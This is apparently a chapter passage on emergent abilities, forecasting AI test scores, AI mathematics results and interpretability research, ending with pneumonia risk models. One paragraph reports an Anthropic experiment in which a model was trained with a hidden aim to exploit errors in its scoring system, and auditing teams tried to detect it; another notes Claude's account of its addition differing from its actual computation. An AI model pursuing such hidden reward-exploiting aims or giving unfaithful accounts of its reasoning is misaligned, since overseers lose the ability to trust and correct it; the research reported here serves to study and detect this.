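| Comparing a word's meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models, and Wei and colleagues warned against treating these sizes as fixed thresholds. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used a similar amount of computation in training. Better training data might also lower the size needed for an ability to appear.

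Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation in 2023. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
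|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80 has improved a lot, but its score is still only 11%. The smaller rise from 0.80 to 0.99 takes the score to 90%. A small test hides even more of the early improvement. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would usually score zero on 100 questions, and a researcher might conclude that it could not do the task at all.

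Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too, even though each answer is a single choice. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.24 and a wrong one 0.26 gets no credit, but it would get full credit if those two probabilities were reversed.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by rescoring GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems. They counted how many tokens a person would have to add, remove or replace to correct each one, and the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, they found that more than 92% of the abilities Jason Wei had listed as emergent appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

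That percentage would mean little if most of the tasks used those two scores anyway. A better test was to keep the tasks and change the score. When the researchers did this for LaMDA on some of the multiple-choice tasks, the jumps disappeared. They could also create jumps by changing the score. A family of small image networks improved smoothly at reproducing pictures, but seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when the researchers counted only pictures whose error fell below a cut-off.

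### Smooth in hindsight

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, concludes that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

The scoring method can explain part of the sudden improvement in GPT-3's addition. If each answer has three digits and errors in the digits are independent, whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy rises more gradually than the whole-answer score, but still steeply. The GPT-3 family also has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows how accuracy changes between those sizes.

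Several researchers replied in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Jason Wei argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. A total with three of its four digits correct is of little use to a customer. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University raised what seems to be a better objection, that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would jump or when, so the abilities were "still unpredictable".

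Suppose a forecaster knows that a task needs ten correct tokens and predicts that the next model will get each token right 90% of the time. If the true figure is 95%, the forecast is off by only five percentage points per token, but the model will get the whole answer right about 60% of the time instead of the predicted 35%. The forecaster also needs a separate way to estimate per-token accuracy on this particular task, because the general scaling law does not predict it.

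There is also evidence that some turning points are not caused by the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size, using MMLU and a set of Chinese exams. Besides accuracy, it used two smoother measures: the probability given to the right answer and the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures began to improve only after the loss had dropped below a certain level. This helps a little with prediction because researchers can forecast the loss, but they still have to find the level for each task, normally by waiting for a model to cross it.

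Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that both kinds of ability may exist. They also discussed an idea from Eric Michaud and others, that text requires many separate skills and larger networks have room for more of them. If there were 10,000 equally useful skills and each appeared suddenly at a different network size, each would account for only a ten-thousandth of the total improvement, and the average would look smooth. Nobody has established that language works like this, but it is one way the scaling curve and the sudden jumps could both be real.

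### Forecasts of test scores

The natural way to forecast a model's test score is to predict its loss from the computation used to train it, then predict the score from the loss. The second step is less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

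*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law when one group trains all the models under controlled conditions. But companies train their models in different ways, and the scores are noisy.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a trained neural network instead of a formula to make forecasts. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from how its accuracy has changed during training and from its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on kinds of models and tasks it was not trained on. The result is useful, but a low average error can hide a few large misses, and the method can only forecast results on tests that already exist. The paper also found that some scores rise steadily with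 scale, others level off, and a few get worse.

Human forecasters have been wrong too. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for forecasters to predict the best score any model would achieve by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. They predicted about 13%, but the best score was about 50%. On MMLU they predicted 57%, and the best score was 67.5%. The top MATH score came from a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text and that wrote out its working, so an accurate forecast required anticipating changes in method as well as model size.

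### Did a Google model teach itself Bengali?

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google AI system had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it supposedly had not been trained in. James Manyika, a Google executive, told the programme that with very little prompting in Bengali, the system could now translate all of it.

Margaret Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, replied that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. Bengali made up only about 0.026% of the 780 billion tokens, but that was still roughly 200 million tokens. Wilcox and colleagues had equated 8 billion words and word fragments with eight human lifetimes of language. By that very rough measure, PaLM had received about a fifth of a lifetime of Bengali.

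Google then defended a smaller claim, that it had trained PaLM to continue text in many languages, including Bengali, but not specifically to translate or to answer questions. This is probably true, and it is an example of the same thing as "house: maison", which is much less mysterious than a program learning a language from nothing. The mistake on television was about what the training data contained, so people could correct it by reading the list of languages, without understanding the inside of the model.

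### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Companies still report abilities they did not aim for. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. According to Scientific American, AI systems had failed spectacularly at this kind of problem until that year. OpenAI said that it had built a general reasoning system and had not specifically trained it for the olympiad, and its researcher Noam Brown said that the result surprised even people inside the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. In April 2026 Anthropic also said that it had not explicitly trained its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws, and it attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work.

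These statements describe what a company was trying to do. Like Google's, they do not rule out a great deal of relevant training. Large amounts of training code presumably include many flaws and repairs, so a model's makers might have expected it to get better at finding flaws, even if they could not have said how good it would become.

OpenAI's next attempts at mathematics improved greatly between February and August 2026. In February, its model tried ten research problems. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five of the proofs were probably correct and admitted that it had been wrong to believe a sixth at first. In August, it published ten results on long-open problems, all from an early version of its next model. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding them cost roughly $2,000 in total.

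On 28 August OpenAI began training another model, and by 5 September a group of agents (copies of a model working on a task by themselves) had used it to resolve the famous Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The proof shows that they can. OpenAI had not planned the attempt far ahead. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), it said that on 1 September it heard rumours that someone had resolved two problems of this rank. The rumours and a "step change in performance" in its own model led it to try the model on all such problems still open. OpenAI learned that the model could resolve one by trying it, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

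As with Bengali, it was unclear whether the model had already seen relevant material in training. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and the two had put their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI tool. In an account quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the new model had trained on those sessions. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training, so outsiders cannot be sure how much of the proof was new to the model.

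By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged that the pace had surprised the company's mathematicians. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

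Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release in more detail:

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Problems with a solution or progress, out of about 4,000 tried | 9% |
| Of those 372: solved completely | 63% |
| Of those 372: solved in special cases | 27% |
| Of those 372: with a complete proof that a computer has checked | 42% |
| Of those 372: settled by a counterexample | 21% |

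OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

The 9% is far below the 45% success rate OpenAI had announced earlier. The two figures may well be for very different lists of problems, in which case neither is much use for forecasting the success rate on a third list. Predicting which problems a model will solve is even harder. One of the October papers concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain points connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had never ruled out any strip of fixed width beside that line, and the model's 199-page proof ruled out a quarter of the region where the points could have been. The mathematician Frank Calegari commented that no one had imagined anybody would prove this without also proving the whole hypothesis.

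So the model's abilities were very uneven. It got a result that experts had thought out of reach, but it neither solved nor made publishable progress on about nine problems in ten. Because it usually had only one prompt and a few hours for each problem, those failures, like GPT-3's early scores, are weak evidence of what a model cannot do. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can hardly tell how much the wording mattered. More effort seems to help. The paper on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more than three hours of computing.

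## How much of what a model learned can be worked out afterwards?

Researchers can sometimes explain an ability after a model has learned it, even if nobody predicted it. *Interpretability* is the study of a trained model's insides to work out what it computes. Researchers have explained a few tiny networks almost completely, but only small parts of large ones.

### A network that adds by turning

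The clearest success in working out what a model learned is a network that does modular addition, where totals start again at 0 after reaching a limit. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the numbers 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained a small *transformer*, the attention-based type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, and the symbols themselves didn't indicate that 8 comes after 7.

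When Neel Nanda took the trained weights apart, he found trigonometry. The network had placed the numbers around circles, and it added two numbers by adding their angles:

1. Turn a and b into the angles wa and wb, and store the cosine and sine of each. Here w is 360k/113 degrees, for some whole number k.
2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   - cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
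   - sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
4. Do this for several values of k and add up the scores.

The method is easier to follow with ten numbers instead of 113. Take 7 + 4, which wraps round to 1. With k = 1, each number is 36 degrees further round the circle than the last, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 4 is at 144:

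- Cosine of the total: (−0.31 × −0.81) − (−0.95 × 0.59) = 0.81
- Sine of the total: (−0.95 × −0.81) + (−0.31 × 0.59) = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 36 degrees, which is where the number 1 sits. But the neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, also get a high score, so a small error could tip the choice. Adding the scores for k = 3 separates them:

| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 3 | Total |
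|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.5 |
| 9 or 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 8 or 4 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 7 or 5 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The real network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and his colleagues tested their account by changing the network, because it is easy to see a pattern in a large table of numbers and imagine an algorithm behind it. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, its loss on new sums fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so the formula worked slightly better than the network's own output. They also identified ten directions in the activity of the middle layer, a cosine and a sine for each k. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing only them raised it to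 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. This is much stronger evidence than researchers had for the sentiment unit, which a classifier could do without.

### Why the ability arrived late

The network soon got all its training sums right, but it did badly on new ones until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Burda and Edwards had discovered it by accident at OpenAI when they left their experiments running.

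Once they knew the finished algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the five values of k, and how well it did on the training sums without them. Training turned out to have three phases:

- **Passes 0 to 1,400.** The network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five values of k.
- **Passes 1,400 to 9,400.** The trigonometric method gradually took over on the training sums. Performance on new sums barely moved, because the memorised answers were still getting in the way.
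- **Passes 9,400 to 14,000.** The network lost its memorised answers, and performance on new sums suddenly improved.

The first method already got every training sum right, but training still builds a second, apparently because of *weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the weights. The trigonometric method gets the same answers with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also analyses the delay as a competition between a memorising part of the network and a generalising part. Nanda's networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay.

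So the sudden jump came after 8,000 passes of steady progress that the usual test did not detect. This partly supports the view that other abilities that appear abruptly also have gradual causes. But the researchers had to finish training the network and analyze how it worked before they knew which five values of k to measure, and they still had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

### The same sums by another method

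Even when researchers can explain one network, a similar one may work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used Nanda's method, which they call the Clock. A second transformer, whose attention was fixed so that it always weighted its inputs equally, also put the numbers on circles but used a different method, the Pizza.

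The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers. In the ten-number example, the midpoints of nearly all pairs that add up to 1, such as 7 and 4 or 0 and 1, lie on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The exceptions are pairs directly opposite each other on the circle, whose midpoint is always the centre. For example, 3 and 8 have the same midpoint as 2 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 9.

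No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some come close, and the network compensated by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. When the researchers isolated single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once or used more complicated methods.

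Clock and Pizza can count as the same algorithm or different ones, depending on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of identifying a number from its remainders.

A network can also look unreadable because researchers are analysing it with the wrong mathematics. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every possible k, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they looked complicated because the analysis was suited to addition, and that an analysis suited to multiplication reveals a simple method based on logarithms. With numbers that wrap round at 7, for example, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6, so 2 × 6 is 3²⁺³ = 3⁵, which wraps round to 5. The network turns multiplication into addition,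 which it already has a good way to do.

### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc may flip several times during a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the network was never given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It had not just memorised games, because a second network, trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

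The researchers then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A linear probe got at least 20% of squares wrong, but a probe with a middle layer got the error down to 1.7%. The second probe's error was about 25% on an untrained network, so training had clearly added something. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, a probe this powerful might be working out part of the board itself instead of reading it from the network.

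Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler answer. Earlier linear probes had been trained to detect black and white discs, but the network represented discs as "mine" and "yours", which swap after every move. A linear probe trained on those labels got 99.6% of squares right. This makes sense in hindsight because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs to learn them only once. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how accurate a probe could be if it ignored flipped discs. A linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect board.

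Li and his colleagues also tested whether the network used its internal board to predict moves. They changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. With the simpler probe, Nanda and colleagues did as well just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activity. A probe alone could not have shown that the network used the board, and the earlier searches for grammar had the same limitation.

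### Where the maps break down

The network's internal board explains only part of how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board became fully correct. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Yet editing the board still changed the network's choices in late games, which suggests that it uses both the board and a cruder rule. There is also evidence that it builds the board from many separate rules for small areas instead of one general procedure. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that the total probability it gives to illegal moves is low but rises to 7.1% by move 58.

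A bigger problem appeared in a second network, which Li and his colleagues had trained on championship games. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether each network treats two games that reach the same board in the same way, as the rules require. They also replaced some of the networks' moves with random legal ones and checked whether the networks could still finish the game legally:

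| | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| First choice is illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Nonlinear probe gets a square wrong (best layer) | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Passes the same-board test | 98% | 0% |
| Finishes legally with 10% of moves replaced | 97% | 5% |

The 0% comes from a very strict test. To pass, a network must give every move in its sampled continuations at least a 1% chance after both games, and a network that imitates experts may reasonably give a legal but foolish move less than that. The last row shows a clearer failure. A probe could read over 90% of the squares from the championship network, but a few unusual moves were enough to make the network play illegally. The cause could be the kind of game or the number of games, since the championship network had only about 112,000 to learn from. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World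 Model Hypothesis*, report that six other kinds of language model also learned the Othello board, but a network that has learned the board may still play illegally.

Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One network found the shortest route 97% of the time. When the researchers forced it to take a random legal turn at 1% of steps, it completed only 69% of its journeys, and when they raised the rate to 10%, it completed only 8%. They also reconstructed a map from routes produced by a network trained on random walks. The map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist, even though nearly every turn the network proposed was legal.

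*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a smaller example, using a sliding puzzle with 15 numbered tiles and one empty space. Aatish Bhatia trained a small GPT on a million solutions that one program had produced for randomly scrambled boards. The model made exactly the same moves as that program on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. But it failed on a board that was one move from being solved. Given a solved board, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that could not move. It gave its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

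Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the million training boards probably included none. Every solution passes through nearly solved boards at the end, but the model had probably never had to start from one. Bhatia's tests measure the model's behaviour and do not reveal what it computes, but they show that a system able to solve hard puzzles can fail at easy ones.

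### Sparse features

With addition and Othello, researchers knew the rules of the task and could guess what to look for. Nobody has a list of what a large language model keeps track of, and superposition mixes many things together in the same units. The most common way to separate them is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity. It works like this:

1. Run a great deal of text through the language model and record the vector h of activity in one layer.
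2. Describe each h as a sum of directions, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the strengths f cannot be negative. There are usually many more directions than units in the layer.
3. Train the directions, and the way the autoencoder chooses the strengths, to make this as small as possible: (squared difference between h and the sum) + λ × (total of the strengths).
4. Read the passages for which a feature is strongest, and give it a name.
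5. Turn the feature up or down inside the language model and see whether its output changes as the name suggests.

The penalty λ makes the description *sparse*, meaning that few features are active at once. In the earlier example of three features in two units, A + B gave the vector (0.5, 0.87). Because A, B and C cancel when added in equal amounts, 2A + 2B + C gives the same vector. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so training favors the first. This assumes that the simplest description is the true one, which could be wrong.

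This is how Anthropic extracted its millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers turned this feature up far beyond its normal range, Claude began saying it was the bridge. That is good evidence that the feature is related to the bridge, but it does not explain how Claude answers a question about a bridge.

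### From features to a route

*Circuit tracing* tries to connect the features into a chain from the question to the answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which they published in March 2025. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers traced this as follows:

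1. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, in which sparse features replace the ordinary middle units and imitate their effects.
2. They ran the sentence through the model, kept its attention fixed, and added a correction for whatever the substitute got wrong on this sentence.
3. With attention fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is simply its strength times a weight, so they could calculate every connection.
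4. They discarded the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings. This left a route from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin", plus a shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin".
5. They went back to the original model and replaced the activity for "Texas" with activity for "California". Claude answered "Sacramento".

The last step matters most, because the first four describe a substitute that may not work like the original. The method also doesn't explain the numbers that make up the correction in step 2. Because it keeps the attention fixed, it doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

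### How Claude says it adds

The same study found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, at around 92. The other works out only the last digit, using features that encode the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit features were also active in text that did not look like arithmetic, such as citations where the year can be worked out from a journal's volume number.

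When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The tracing showed no sign of this method. Claude probably learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and learned to explain addition by predicting what people write about it, with nothing in training forcing the two to match. Its explanations are not necessarily wrong, since if Claude writes out the carrying before it answers, those steps can affect the result. But somebody still has to check an explanation that a model gives afterwards.

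Lindsey and his colleagues said tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. Tracing even a short prompt could take a person several hours. A quarter is impressive given that nobody could read such models at all a few years earlier, but it is far from explaining the model, since even a satisfying trace covers only one prompt and leaves out some of the computation.

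### Teaching a program's ideas to grandmasters

If researchers have really found a new idea inside a model, people should be able to learn it. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero chose with good alternatives it had searched but not chosen, and looked for directions in the network's activity that separated the two. They kept only directions that were poorly represented in human games and that another network could learn from examples.

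Four leading grandmasters then took part in three rounds. They first solved puzzles based on some of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, though players at their level would not be expected to learn much chess in an afternoon. But each round had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain was about one extra puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves without the selected concepts, so the players may just have got used to the style of the puzzles. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, as networks do, without being given definitions. Afterwards, people could describe the concepts only loosely, for instance as unusual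 combinations of plans.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They found that its network represents the best future moves in a line of play, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. So at least part of what might look like intuition in that network is a form of looking ahead.

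### Are sparse features useful?

By 2025 some of the researchers who had developed sparse autoencoders had doubts about them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to use them to detect harmful requests, including requests worded differently from those in training. An ordinary linear probe did better and needed much less computation. The team published the negative results in March 2025 and gave the method a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, covered 113 datasets and also found that sparse features had no consistent advantage over simpler methods, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong.

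Others questioned whether the features are really parts of the model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity with different random starting points, and in one large model only about 30% of the features matched. Many more should have matched if the method were uncovering a fixed list of the model's concepts. This looks like another case of the Rashomon effect, now affecting the tool researchers use to explain the model.

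Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that these tests judge sparse features on the wrong task. A probe works better when people already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it, but sparse features are for discovering things that nobody thought to label. This defence seems fair, and the chess study shows why such discovery is useful, although it used a different method. But success at discovery is harder to measure, because there are no known answers to check the results against.

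In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's insides and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. However, the three teams succeeded partly because they had the training data, and they were looking for an aim that the researchers had planted.

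### The field in 2026

DeepMind continued to use the method, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, describe it as the largest open set of such tools so far. DeepMind calls it "a microscope" and hopes it will help researchers find cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal computation, as it did when Claude described carrying the 1. The comparison is a little generous, because two sparse autoencoders can differ in 70% of what they find. Still, the open release lets people outside the large companies check for themselves, which they cannot do with the strongest closed models.

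The same month, Nanda, who by then led DeepMind's interpretability team, and his colleagues argued for a more practical approach. They said researchers should choose problems that matter for safety and use the simplest method that makes measurable progress, rather than reverse-engineer whole networks, as he had done with modular addition. Nanda had already noted in his earlier paper that the addition work took a great deal of manual effort on one tiny network.

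VandeHei and Allen report that by September 2026 every leading AI company had a team trying to understand its own models. On 1 September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". *Auditing* here means searching a model for aims or behaviour that its makers don't want. Hubinger thought that keeping up would take new techniques, which might come from interpretability, for example.

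## When can a model that nobody can explain be trusted?

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients.

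Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. One of the other models was a list of rules that a program had learned from the data, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

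Anyone could read that rule and delete it. The networks had learned from the same patients, so they had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to repair this, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried more about what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patient's features into a probability. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but a person could correct it by changing one weight.

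Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. It has one curve for each feature and a few more terms for pairs of features, and it adds up the results:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a probability of 10%. Being over 85 adds about 0.35, which raises the probability to 14% if everything else is average. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises it to about 30% or more. A doctor can check whether each curve makes sense.

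The new model also learned that asthma lowered the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Nobody had noticed the last two patterns in the 1990s. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the old network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that the researchers missed them because the rule-learning program produced no rules for them. Nobody seems to have examined the old network to confirm this, but it suggests that the researchers were right to worry.

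Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die if they receive the usual care, while a doctor deciding on that care needs to know what would happen without it.

### How much accuracy did the researchers give up?

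Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural networks on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression. That sounds like a large sacrifice. The figures appear to come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which predicted not only death but also intensive care and severe complications:

| Data | Logistic regression | Another readable model | Neural network |
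|---|---|---|---|
| 2,287 patients, any serious outcome | 0.774 | 0.851 (rules) | 0.863 |
| 14,199 patients, death (2015 analysis) | 0.843 | 0.857 (curves) | not given |

On the smaller set, the learned rules did almost as well as the network, and the difference was not statistically significant. Logistic regression did badly partly because it got worse with more training data. It scored 0.829 with 800 training cases but lower with 1,601, perhaps because of the way it selected variables.

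On the larger set, Caruana and colleagues put the old network's advantage over logistic regression at only about 0.02. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on 4,352 held-out patients from this set. When each model classed the same share of patients as likely survivors, the death rates in those groups differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers estimated that they would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to reliably distinguish the other models from logistic regression. They also listed the difficulty of inspecting their network as a weakness, even though it had only about 600 weights.

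So the researchers gave up little by rejecting the networks. The choice would have been harder if the networks had been much better.

### What a held-out test establishes

The pneumonia models did well on held-out tests, but such tests cover only cases from the same circumstances as the training data. Like those in the training data, the asthmatic patients in the test had received intensive care, so most of them survived, and rating them as low risk improved a model's score.

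The 2005 paper shows how easily this can happen. The researchers calculated that the network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, five of whom had a serious outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, five of whom also had a serious outcome. The researchers estimated that hospitals across the United States might save nearly $1.5 billion a year if they followed the network. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done just as well at home. The researchers stated this assumption and called their analysis preliminary. Adding more patients from the same records could not have tested the assumption, because the records don't show how patients treated in hospital would have done at home.

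A model can also score well on a test and still be unsafe, because accuracy counts all errors equally. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained a series of rule-based models, each with a different penalty for labelling a patient who died as low risk. The most accurate model classified about 89.9% of the test patients correctly by calling nearly everyone low risk, and about 10% of the patients it called low risk died. The doctors on the project wanted that figure to be near 1%. A model that met this standard was right about only 44.6% of the patients, because it called many survivors high risk.

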